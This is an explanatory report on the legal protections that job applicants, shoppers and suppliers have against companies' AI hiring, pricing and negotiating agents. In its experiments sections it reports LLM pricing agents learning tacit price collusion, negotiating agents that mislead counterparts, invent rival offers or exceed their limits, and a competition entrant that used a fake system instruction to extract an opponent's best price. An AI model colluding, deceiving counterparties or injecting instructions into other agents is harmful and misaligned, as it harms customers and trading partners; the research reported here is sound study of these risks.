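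The FCRA also excludes reports that contain only information about a person's dealings with whoever makes the report (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). That exclusion might protect a retailer whose agent reads only the application and the retailer's own records. National Law Review suggests that the court may have to consider the same exclusion for AI hiring tools.

A retailer that builds its own agent still has some duties. If it buys a background report and feeds it to the agent, that report is still a consumer report, and the applicant keeps her rights over it. She could, for example, correct a false criminal record, but she could not demand to see the score the agent produced from the report.

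It is less clear whether the definition covers the company that supplies the underlying model. If the retailer sends each CV to a model on an AI company's servers, that company receives a fee, evaluates information about a person and returns a score to another firm. Read literally, the definition comes close to covering this. But it also requires the purpose of providing consumer reports. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model can say that it has no such purpose, and it may not know what its customer is doing.

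The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau read the FCRA broadly in *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024). It stated that the FCRA often covers worker scores that employers obtain from third parties. In a passage that Kistler and Bhaumik quote, it added that a developer could be covered if it used data from other employers or public sources to generate the scores. The bureau withdrew this guidance in 2025, according to Built In, so the plaintiffs now have to rely on the statute.

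Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that employers integrate its software into their own systems for internal use (summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). This in effect asks the court to treat a bought tool like an in-house one. The motion still appears to be pending. If Eightfold wins, applicants may have no FCRA rights against either kind of tool. A win for the plaintiffs would give employers a new reason to build their own tools.

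### New York City's audit law

New York City requires employers to publish some of the evidence about bias that applicants lack. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies when an employer uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool.

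The law applies to companies that use a screening agent, whether they built it or bought it. It is stricter than the EU AI Act in one respect, because it bars anyone who helped develop the tool from auditing it, whereas the AI Act will let a retailer assess its own recruitment system. But the audit compares results only by sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not reveal that an agent marks down applicants over fifty.

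Few employers seem to publish the required audit reports and notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some may not have used an automated tool. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, for instance because recruiters gave more weight to their own judgement. Employers make that decision themselves and do not have to publish it. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the law required one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results were less willing to publish them.

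The city could have found out more than the students, but its checks were not thorough. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, staff misdirected 75% of the calls.

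Job applicants mainly face a remedy gap. Local Law 144 already applies when an employer uses its own tool, so changing when the law applies would not produce more audits. Applicants have a right to notice, but an applicant who gets none can't tell whether the employer broke the law or had no tool, and the agency that could find out rarely checked. Some audits may be missing because of a coverage gap, since a tool falls outside the law's definition if recruiters have enough influence over the decision. Nobody can tell how many without inspecting the employers' systems.

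Inspections are also the obvious remedy, and they may have begun. Mills reports that the department started proactive investigations in January 2026 and has since issued its first real fines, but names no employers and gives no amounts. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day.

### Illinois and California

Illinois and California have added AI rules to their general employment discrimination laws, giving applicants a more direct way to act on violations. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or from using ZIP codes as a proxy for one. The law, which also covers in-house agents, requires employers to tell applicants that they use AI for these decisions. An applicant can complain to the state's human rights agency and may later go to court.

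California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring took effect in October 2025. Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* notes that vendors may count as employers' agents under the state's discrimination law, which is close to the theory in *Mobley*. The rules on evidence are more useful to an applicant screened by an employer's in-house AI agent. Employers must keep their automated-decision data for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias and how they responded to the results. An applicant who suspects discrimination still has to bring a claim before she can demand those records, but the employer should have them.

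## What protection do customers have against a pricing agent?

Shoppers have less legal protection against a pricing agent than job applicants have against a screening agent. Shops may generally charge different people different prices, and the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions and Colorado's new act mostly do not cover ordinary retail prices. Shoppers therefore depend mainly on consumer and competition law.

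The protections address two different problems. In **individual pricing**, an agent estimates what one customer is willing to pay and charges her accordingly. In **market-wide pricing**, agents keep prices high at several sellers at once, either because the sellers share data or because the agents learn not to undercut each other.

### How individual pricing works

Suppose a lamp costs the retailer €30 and 100 shoppers look at it. Twenty of them would pay up to €60 and the other 80 up to €40. If the retailer has to charge everyone the same price, €40 is best, because all 100 shoppers buy and the retailer makes a profit of €1,000. At €60 only 20 would buy, and the profit would be €600. A pricing agent that can tell the two groups apart charges the 20 shoppers €60 and everyone else €40. The retailer's profit rises to €1,400, and the extra €400 comes entirely from the 20 shoppers who each pay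 €20 more.

Individual pricing can also help shoppers. If 60 of the 100 would pay €60, the best single price is €60, and 40 people go without a lamp. The agent can sell to those 40 at €40 without charging anyone else more. So whether shoppers gain or lose depends on the single price the retailer would otherwise have charged, and no outsider can observe that price.

### Evidence on individual pricing

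The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, began studying "surveillance pricing" in July 2024. It ordered eight companies to provide information about tools that use personal data to set prices. In January 2025, the FTC (2025) published its staff's first findings, based on documents from six firms that supply other companies with advice or software. beSpacific's *FTC Surveillance Pricing Study* names the six firms, which include Mastercard, McKinsey and the pricing software company PROS.

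FTC staff found that such firms have access to data customers provide, data from other sources and inferences about customers, and that their tools can use all of it to influence the price someone sees. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said retailers frequently did this, using details as small as a shopper's mouse movements. Documents from suppliers are good evidence of what their tools can do but weaker evidence of what any shop charged. The commissioners voted 3–2 to publish. Ferguson, one of the two who objected, said releasing initial observations from a study of this kind was unprecedented.

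A study of suppliers also misses any agent that a retailer built for itself. The FTC's next round may uncover such agents. In October 2026 it ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026).

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) is the best test so far of the prices shoppers see. The US think tank ran five tests on the grocery platform Instacart in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In each test, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their baskets at the same time, then sent in screenshots of the prices. The researchers could use 193 of the 437 submissions.

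Instacart showed different volunteers different prices for 74% of the items. On those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7%. At one Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost some people $114.34 and others $123.93.

The experiment showed that people saw different prices, but not that the prices depended on who they were. The researchers compared volunteers by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart and found no meaningful differences. Instacart replied that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal data. Random assignment would weaken the estimate that these differences could cost a family of four $1,200 a year, because the family would have to be assigned to the expensive group again and again.

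Random tests still matter to shoppers, because a seller can use them to learn which products people will buy at a higher price. One part of the experiment also comes close to a case of an own-use agent. Instacart said that retailers control their prices on its platform, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices, added its own markup and tested how large the markup should be.

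In December 2025, Instacart stopped showing customers different prices for the same product, as Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports. But it took hundreds of coordinated volunteers to reveal the practice, because a single shopper sees only one price and can't tell from it that others see a different one.

### Laws triggered by personal data

Several laws now apply when a seller uses personal data to set a price.

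| Law | Trigger | What the seller must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Rights Directive, since 2022 | Automated decision-making personalises a price, for example in an online shop | Tell the customer before she buys |
| New York State's disclosure act, since 2025 | An algorithm sets a price using the customer's personal data | Display a notice |
| New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act, signed July 2026 | A seller uses personal data to price groceries | Stop |
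| New York City's ban, passed November 2026 | A business uses personal data to charge people different prices | Stop, apart from genuine discounts and rewards |

None of these triggers depends on who built the software or whether anyone sold it, so a retailer's in-house pricing agent is covered in the same way as a bought one if the retailer sells in these places.

**Disclosure.** The disclosure rules have a duty gap. New York's notice reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA," but as Groundwork Collaborative points out, the law does not require the company to say which data it used or whether the data raised or lowered the price. Neither does the EU rule. A shopper who sees the lamp at €60 with such a notice can't tell whether she is getting a discount or paying €20 extra. The notice may still prompt her to log out, try another device or look at another shop.

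Both rules also leave out prices that vary for other reasons. The EU duty does not cover prices that change with demand or the time of day unless the seller also profiles customers. If Instacart's description of its tests is accurate, neither rule would have required a notice, although some shoppers paid up to 23% more than their neighbours.

The EU may add stricter rules. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, and its 2025 consultation covered unfair personalisation and pricing. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text, so the notice will be the only protection for the retailer's European customers for some time.

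Several US states and cities have acted to ban surveillance pricing. MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) reports that the state's act covers data collected online and through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring in shops. Smalley reports that Connecticut and Maryland have similar bans, that Seattle adopted one in October 2026, and that New York City's council approved its own by 44 votes to 5. New York State's legislature passed a ban in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November. Colorado is not among the states Smalley lists, and the sponsors of a 2025 bill there gave up after industry opposition.

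*NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) reports that the city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each transaction that breaks the ban. That could be a severe penalty for a company whose agent prices thousands of sales a day.

The exception for discounts may be hard to police. The retailer could raise its standard price for the lamp to €60 and send a €20 coupon to the 80 shoppers who would otherwise not buy. Everyone would then pay what the agent wanted to charge. The city's exception covers only discounts that are "legitimate and transparent", so officials could object, but they would have to distinguish this coupon from an ordinary loyalty offer. The Instacart tests included a related trick, in which all the volunteers at one store paid $4.99 for a bottle of ketchup but saw crossed-out "original" prices ranging from $5.29 to $5.59.

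Enforcement also requires someone to notice a violation. Smalley describes public evidence of surveillance pricing as limited, though many people suspect that supermarkets, airlines and ride-hailing companies use it widely. A ban gives the authorities a reason to demand a company's pricing records, which neither shoppers nor journalists can do.

### How agents can keep prices high across a market

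Market-wide pricing needs no personal data. Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them €30. Every week 100 people buy one from whichever shop is cheaper, and they split evenly if the prices match. At €50, each shop sells 50 lamps and earns €1,000 a week. If one shop cuts its price to €45, it sells all 100 lamps that week and earns €1,500. But if the other shop then drops to €35 and the first has to match it, each earns only €250 a week. After two weeks, the shop that cut its price first has made €1,750 instead of the €2,000 it would have made at €50, and it falls further behind every week.

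An agent that has learned this pattern leaves the price at €50. The agent at the other shop does the same, so customers pay €15 more than they would at €35. The agents have not exchanged a message, and the shops' owners may not have wanted this.

Sharing data makes this easier. If both shops send their sales figures to the same pricing company, its software can detect a price cut immediately, or recommend a price of €50 to both.

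### Experiments on learned collusion

The finding that pricing agents can learn to collude on their own comes mainly from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated competing sellers that used Q-learning, in which an algorithm tries different prices and gradually favours those that earn the most over time. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one undercut the others, they punished it by lowering their own prices for a while, and then prices gradually returned to the high level. But Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, during which rivals can exploit it, so economists doubted that many real sellers would use it this way.

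In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) showed that language models don't need this training. They had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds and told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest colluding, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Each unit cost 1 to supply. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of 1.47, while a monopolist controlling both firms would have charged 1.92.

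Agents told that a lower price usually sells more ended up charging about 1.69 on average. Prices were substantially higher, and sometimes above the monopoly price, when the instructions emphasized profit instead. In February 2026 the researchers repeated this profit-focused version with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Its prices averaged 1.79, so the problem remained after two years of progress in language models.

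The agents apparently set high prices partly to avoid starting price wars. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in their runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set the next price again. It chose substantially higher prices than it had originally. A shopkeeper would struggle to predict this. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

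Most of these experiments matched identical agents, but real sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using agents built mainly on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period, while "short-sighted" agents cared only about immediate profit.

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
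|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals and data brought prices down, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The result for three sellers suggests that adding one more competitor does not always help. With five sellers, collusion mostly disappeared, which suggests that the risk of collusion is greatest for products that only a few shops sell.

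Prices also depend on how a company sets up its agent. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied agents that set prices for sellers of identical products. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full history of rivals' prices kept prices high when competing with each other. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and revised their plans only every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's instructions and underlying model is not enough. As with bias in hiring, the model's developer therefore can't vouch for an agent that the retailer sets up itself.

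All of these are simulations of simple markets. Real markets have provided less evidence, but Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. This is consistent with the algorithms learning not to undercut each other, since a single competitor without one could still start a price war.

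### Competition law and RealPage

US and EU competition law prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices. Breaking this rule requires an agreement or, in the EU, at least a looser kind of coordination called a concerted practice. If the retailer and a rival agreed to have their agents hold the lamp at €50, both would break the law even if each had built its own agent.

A company that watches its rivals' prices and decides by itself not to undercut them has not agreed to anything. Courts allow human managers to do this, and the same reasoning would probably protect a company whose agent does it. Dominant companies have further duties, but few retailers are dominant. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, a US Justice Department official warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The official was telling companies to understand their pricing agents, but the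 warning does not make independent pricing illegal.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential lease information, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. Under a settlement the department announced in November 2025, RealPage may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

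Keppo and colleagues see their finding on unequal data as support for the theory behind this case. The support is limited, because only one of the two sellers in their experiment lost access to its rival's past prices, while the settlement restricts what the software can do for every landlord that uses it. The settlement also binds RealPage, so a large landlord could keep using an agent it had trained on its own leases.

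### California's AB 325

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more persons use and that uses competitor data to recommend, set or influence a price or another commercial term. Nobody may use or distribute one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce someone else into adopting the price it recommends. The act also makes it easier to sue, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the companies.

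| Pricing agent | Is it a common pricing algorithm? |
|---|---|
| A vendor's tool that pools data from competing shops | Yes |
| A vendor's tool that uses only each shop's own data | Probably not, because it uses no competitor data |
| An in-house agent that uses only the retailer's own data | No |
| An in-house agent that also reads rivals' public prices | Probably not, because only one company uses it |
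| Rivals' in-house agents built on the same licensed model | Unclear |

In the last row, a customer could argue that the shared model is the common method and that each agent feeds it competitor data. The companies would answer that they each wrote their own instructions and that the model's developer never combined their data. A customer who won that argument would still have to show an agreement or coercion, because AB 325 does not prohibit shared software as such.

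The agents in the experiments would mostly fall outside these laws, because each worked for one firm and learned from prices that its rivals had posted openly. If two Californian shops built such agents independently, neither AB 325 nor the older law on agreements would be likely to apply, although customers would pay as much as if the owners had met to fix the price. A retailer can end up in this gap by replacing a shared pricing tool with one of its own.

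### The case for independent pricing

The law leaves independent pricing alone for good reason. A shop that sees a rival selling a lamp at €45 and drops its own price to €44 is doing what customers want. A rule that stopped agents from responding to rivals' prices would prevent price cuts like this one too. Deciding how much lower a company's price should have been would also be difficult.

Pricing software can also lower prices. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarises its supporters' arguments. There is some evidence that rents adjust faster to market conditions when landlords use the software, so tenants may pay less in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better demand forecasts also tempt cartel members to cheat by cutting their prices. Many simpler pricing algorithms do compete. Bichler and colleagues tested seven of them against each other in every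 combination. Of the 21 markets without the one algorithm that tended to keep prices high, 20 ended up at or near the competitive price, although some took millions of rounds.

This is a good argument against banning pricing agents, but it does not establish that they usually help customers. Software that cuts rents faster in a downturn presumably raises them faster in a boom. The law firm BCLP, in *Will this be on the exam*, treats the FTC staff's finding that surveillance pricing tools could raise sellers' revenues by 2–5% and margins by 1–4% as evidence that the tools can promote competition. But higher margins benefit the seller, and customers share in that benefit only if the agent also finds lower prices for people who would not have bought otherwise. Fish and colleagues mention a study by Adams and colleagues (2026) in which markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms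 that adopted AI pricing. Successful firms may simply be more likely to adopt it, but one would not expect faster markup growth if the main effect were cheaper goods.

One way to address learned collusion without banning independent pricing is to let an authority intervene when competition in a market is failing, even if no company has broken the law. Germany's competition authority has had this power since 2023 and can impose remedies if a sector inquiry finds a serious and lasting disruption of competition. It could, for example, look into a market where a few sellers' in-house agents all keep prices high. The process is slow and covers whole sectors, and a shopper who overpaid €15 for a lamp would not get her money back through it.

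## What protection do suppliers and other businesses have against a company's agent?

Suppliers and other businesses have the least protection of the outsiders a company's agent can affect. Contract law usually holds a company to whatever its agent agrees, but it also holds the supplier to the deal, even if it is a bad one. Most of the rules that help applicants and shoppers do not apply to suppliers. The AI Act's high-risk list leaves out systems that assess only companies, the GDPR protects living people, and Colorado's new act protects consumers. Even a two-person candle maker gets no protection from these laws if it trades as a limited company.

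Businesses have less protection than individuals because a company has no private life and nobody can reject it for its age or sex. The law also expects businesses to read their contracts, take advice and refuse bad offers. Competition law protects them mainly against cartels and dominant firms, and a large buyer can bargain very hard without being dominant or part of a cartel.

### How an agent negotiates a supply contract

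Suppose the retailer wants 10,000 candles. Each costs the candle maker €3.50 to produce, and the retailer would pay up to €4.20. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they are bargaining over how to split the 70 cents.

The purchasing department first gives the agent a **mandate** to pay no more than €4.20, and to ask for 60 days to pay but accept 30 if necessary. Pactum, which sells negotiating software, says on its page *Capture savings* that the customer sets such rules and limits before launch, and that the software refers anything outside them to the customer's staff.

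The agent then offers €3.60 with payment after 60 days. The candle maker's owner asks for €4.30 and 30 days. A few messages later the agent offers €4.00 and 45 days, and she accepts. Her acceptance creates a contract, although perhaps nobody at the retailer has read the exchange. She makes 50 cents a candle and never learns that the agent could have paid another 20 cents, or €2,000 on the whole order.

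Walmart was an early user of such software. About 20% of its more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than it gained (Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*). Walmart licensed Pactum's chatbot in 2019 and began a pilot in Canada in January 2021, according to DeWitt (2022), the Walmart manager who revived the project after a delay. The pilot lasted three months and covered 89 suppliers. Walmart hoped to reach agreement with 20% of them and reached it with 64%, according to Packative, which also reports that Walmart later extended the system to more than 2,000 suppliers.

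Agents now handle some of these deals alone. MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart's software settles replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk an expert still approves the final agreement. Pactum lists more than 50 large companies as users of its negotiation software. One of them, Honeywell, has run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%, which presumably means its suppliers wait longer to be paid.

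These figures don't show whether suppliers got good deals. Pactum reports that 90% of suppliers called it the easiest negotiation they had ever had, but an easy negotiation can still end in a low price. These companies licensed their agents instead of building them, but that makes little difference to a supplier, whose rights under contract law depend on what the two sides agreed, not on who wrote the software.

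### Experiments on negotiating agents

A supplier can also use an agent, but in several experiments where two agents bargained, the side with the weaker model generally got a worse deal.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate over real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Compared with negotiations between two strong agents, weak sellers received 9.5% less on average, and the weakest received 14% less. Weak buyers paid only about 2% more. These averages mostly reflect the properties, which cost far more than everything else. Still, a 9.5% cut would lower the candle price from €4.00 to €3.62 and the maker's profit from 50 cents to 12 cents.

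Some agents also ignored their limits. The worst seller agreed to a price below cost in about 8% of cases, and the worst buyer went over budget in about 12%. Some buyers' agents revealed their budget when asked and then paid more than the list price.

Better models have mostly stopped accepting deals that lose money, but the problem has not disappeared. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts and told the agents to reject any deal that would lose them money. Older models such as GPT-4o-mini still accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the flagships. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), however, the more recent Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making offers even though it had information on its own cost or value, and in one example a safeguard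 blocked the trade.

Equally capable models can also divide the gains very differently. When both sides in Liang and Xu's experiment used models from the same provider, the buyer took 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's. The candle maker would earn 42 cents a candle at the first split and 21 cents at the second. The split depended even more on how patient each agent was told to be, and a company that sets up its own agent can choose how patient to make it.

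The side that gets the worse deal may not notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees. In some runs, Anthropic randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying, compared with a median price of $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38 in another. Yet participants rated both models' deals as equally fair. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells both models, but the result agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found.

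An agent's instructions also affect how it negotiates, at least for older models. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all used GPT-4o-mini. The agents then played about 120,000 negotiations against each other. Agents with friendly instructions reached more deals, but when there was a deal, friendly agents earned less and assertive ones earned more.

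One entrant, "Inject+Voss", claimed more value than any other by cheating. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes how the entrant sent the other agent a fake system instruction to list its offers from opening to "best and final", promising that the answer would stay hidden. A supplier's agent that fell for this would reveal its lowest price. The entrant's author worked for a company that provides AI negotiation to major corporations, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such techniques may already influence commercial systems.

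Agents also mislead each other without any instruction to cheat. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in simulated haggling over groceries. A judge model rated honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness. When only one agent knew both sides' price limits, that agent scored between 1.0 and 1.3, which roughly means misleading but technically true. One seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". Misleading the other side did not get the agents better deals. Training them to maximise profit did, but it also made them less honest. An in-house team that tunes its negotiating agent on past savings could therefore make it less honest without intending to.

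### When an agent's agreement is binding

In the United States, an agent can make a binding contract that no human has read. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, as published in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, allows this for deals between two agents or between an agent and a person. Proskauer notes that every state except New York has adopted the Act. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, so it does not protect a supplier against a low price.

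Section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) offers some protection against slips. A person who makes an error while dealing with another company's agent can undo the result if the agent gave her no chance to correct the error, she reports it promptly, and she has not benefited from it. This could help a sales manager who typed €2.90 instead of €3.90. It does not cover errors by the supplier's own agent.

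EU law requires member states to allow electronic contracts but has no general rule on who is responsible for what an autonomous agent agrees to. Hacker and Holweg (2026) explain in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that national laws can already attribute an agent's statements to the company that deploys it, although the remedies for an agent's mistakes differ between countries.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 to fill such gaps. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the Model Law treats an automated system's action as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose. It has legal force only in countries that enact it.

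**Exceeding the mandate.** Suppose the retailer's agent agrees to pay €4.60 a candle, although its limit was €4.20. The candle maker could not have known about the limit, so it can probably hold the retailer to the price. Agency law often treats human negotiators the same way, because outsiders need to rely on what a company's representative tells them. A court would be much less likely to enforce the deal if the price was obviously too high, such as €460 a candle, or if the supplier had tricked the agent with a hidden instruction.

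Hacker and Holweg propose writing this into EU law. A company's internal limits on its agent would affect outsiders only if the outsiders knew or should have known about them. Agents would also carry a machine-readable "traffic light" showing what they may agree to. Hacker and Holweg also want a list of transactions that no agent may conclude, such as selling a company's core assets.

The leading case on mistakes about price is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange through a program that had a fallback price about 250 times the market rate. When a fault at Quoine cut off the program's price data, the exchange's software sold other customers' holdings to B2C2 at that price. No human knew about the trades as they happened. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

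A court can cancel a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other knew it. Since no human was involved in the trades, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed when he wrote the program. He had added the fallback price as a precaution and had not expected anyone to trade at it by mistake, so the contracts stood. The one dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

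The majority's approach depended on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same result. It fits a language model badly, because nobody decides in advance what price the agent will accept. If the candle maker's agent agreed to 40 cents instead of €4.00, the retailer's engineers would know nothing about it, and a test based on their earlier beliefs would hold her to that price. Lord Mance's approach would probably release her. So would the UNCITRAL model law, under which a company cannot rely on an automated action that the other side could not reasonably have expected, if the company knew or should have known this. Neither would help her with a price of €3.55, which is poor but believable.

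**False statements.** Suppose the retailer's agent says that a rival has offered the same candles for €3.40, when no such offer exists. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented alternative offers. Courts tend to tolerate vague bargaining talk such as "that's the best we can do", but someone who signs because of a false statement of fact may be able to cancel the contract or claim damages. Fraud would be hard to prove, because no person at the retailer knew the statement was false. Claims that don't require an intent to deceive are more promising, and a Canadian tribunal has held an airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

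The candle maker has the agent's claim in writing, which is an advantage over someone who haggled by telephone. But she cannot check the claim, because only the retailer knows which offers it received, and she would probably have to sue before she could see them.

### Amazon's buying agent

Some businesses deal with an agent without having agreed to. Amazon's "Buy for Me" shows products from other companies' websites in Amazon's shopping app. When a customer orders one, Amazon's agent buys it for her from the other website. Amazon designed and runs this agent, so it is closer to an own-use agent than Pactum's software is.

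Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and does not sell on Amazon, noticed a flurry of orders from odd Amazon email addresses around Christmas 2025. She was pleased with the extra sales until customers started complaining, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026). The founder of a children's clothing brand found 4,000 of her products on Amazon but had received only about 16 orders through Amazon's agent (The Decoder). Other sellers got orders for items that were out of stock, wrongly priced or mislabelled (BusinessCloud).

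In a survey by a seller named Chua, 145 brands said they believed Amazon had listed their products without consent (Modern Retail, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy* later put the number above 180. These figures are self-reported, so they show that the complaint is common but don't measure how common it is.

Contract law does little for these sellers. Each order creates a sale between the brand and the customer, and Amazon acts only for the customer. The brand and Amazon have no contract about the listing, so Amazon has no terms to break. Amazon says the brand handles delivery, returns and customer service, so if Amazon's listing shows the wrong product, the brand has to deal with the customer's complaint.

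The sellers might have other claims, for example over copied photographs, misused trademarks or misleading listings. Chua consulted an intellectual property lawyer. Such claims are expensive to bring for a small shop that has lost a few sales and some goodwill, and the loss is hard to measure. A duty to disclose the use of AI would not help much, because the agent deals with the shop's checkout software and not with a person. These sellers wanted Amazon to ask first. Amazon apparently wants to be asked too, since it is suing the AI company Perplexity for shopping on Amazon without permission.

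### The case for leaving businesses to bargain

There is a good argument that most businesses do not need special protection. A supplier can refuse an agent's offer, and about a third of the suppliers in Walmart's pilot did not reach a deal. Aggressive tactics can also backfire. In the competition, an agent told to use "ruthless tactics" did poorly because other agents kept walking away. And many small suppliers previously could not negotiate at all and could only accept or reject standard terms. An agent with time for all of them may give them their first chance to ask for something better.

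A supplier can also use an agent of its own. It can license much the same models as the retailer, and it has more to gain from a good one. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 15 percentage points, while changing the buyer's moved it by less than three. General rules limiting hard bargaining could also harm consumers, since a retailer that pays less for candles may charge its customers less.

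This is convincing for a supplier with plenty of other customers, but much less so if the retailer buys 70% of the candle maker's output, because she can't afford to lose that income. Refusing may not end the negotiation either, since Pactum advertises that a buyer can relaunch it with one click when a supplier declines. Large buyers also get much more practice. The MIT centre reports that Maersk's software achieved better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. A firm that negotiates one contract a year with the retailer can't get that much practice just by licensing the same model.

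### Small food suppliers in the EU

EU law already protects some dependent suppliers, but only those that sell agricultural and food products. The 2019 directive on unfair trading practices sorts companies into bands by annual turnover and protects a supplier with a turnover of up to €350 million if the buyer is in a higher band. A jam maker with a turnover of €1 million would be protected against a retailer with a turnover of €40 million, whether or not either is a limited company.

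The directive does not mention AI agents, but it applies to what the buyer does, whether through a manager or an agent.

| What the retailer's agent does | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Gets the jam maker to accept payment after 90 days | Prohibited: the limit is 60 days, or 30 for perishable food |
| Cancels an order of fresh strawberries a week before delivery | Prohibited |
| Changes the price or volume during the contract without agreement | Prohibited |
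| Asks the supplier to pay towards a promotion | Allowed only if both sides agreed to it clearly beforehand |
| Offers a very low price for a new contract | Not covered |

This grocery law suits automated negotiation because companies use these agents to get longer payment terms, among other things, and the law limits those terms even if the supplier agrees to them. If an agent persuades the jam maker to accept 90 days, the retailer still has to pay within 60. She can complain to a national authority and ask it to keep her identity confidential, which matters if she fears losing her main customer. The authority can investigate, demand records and fine the retailer.

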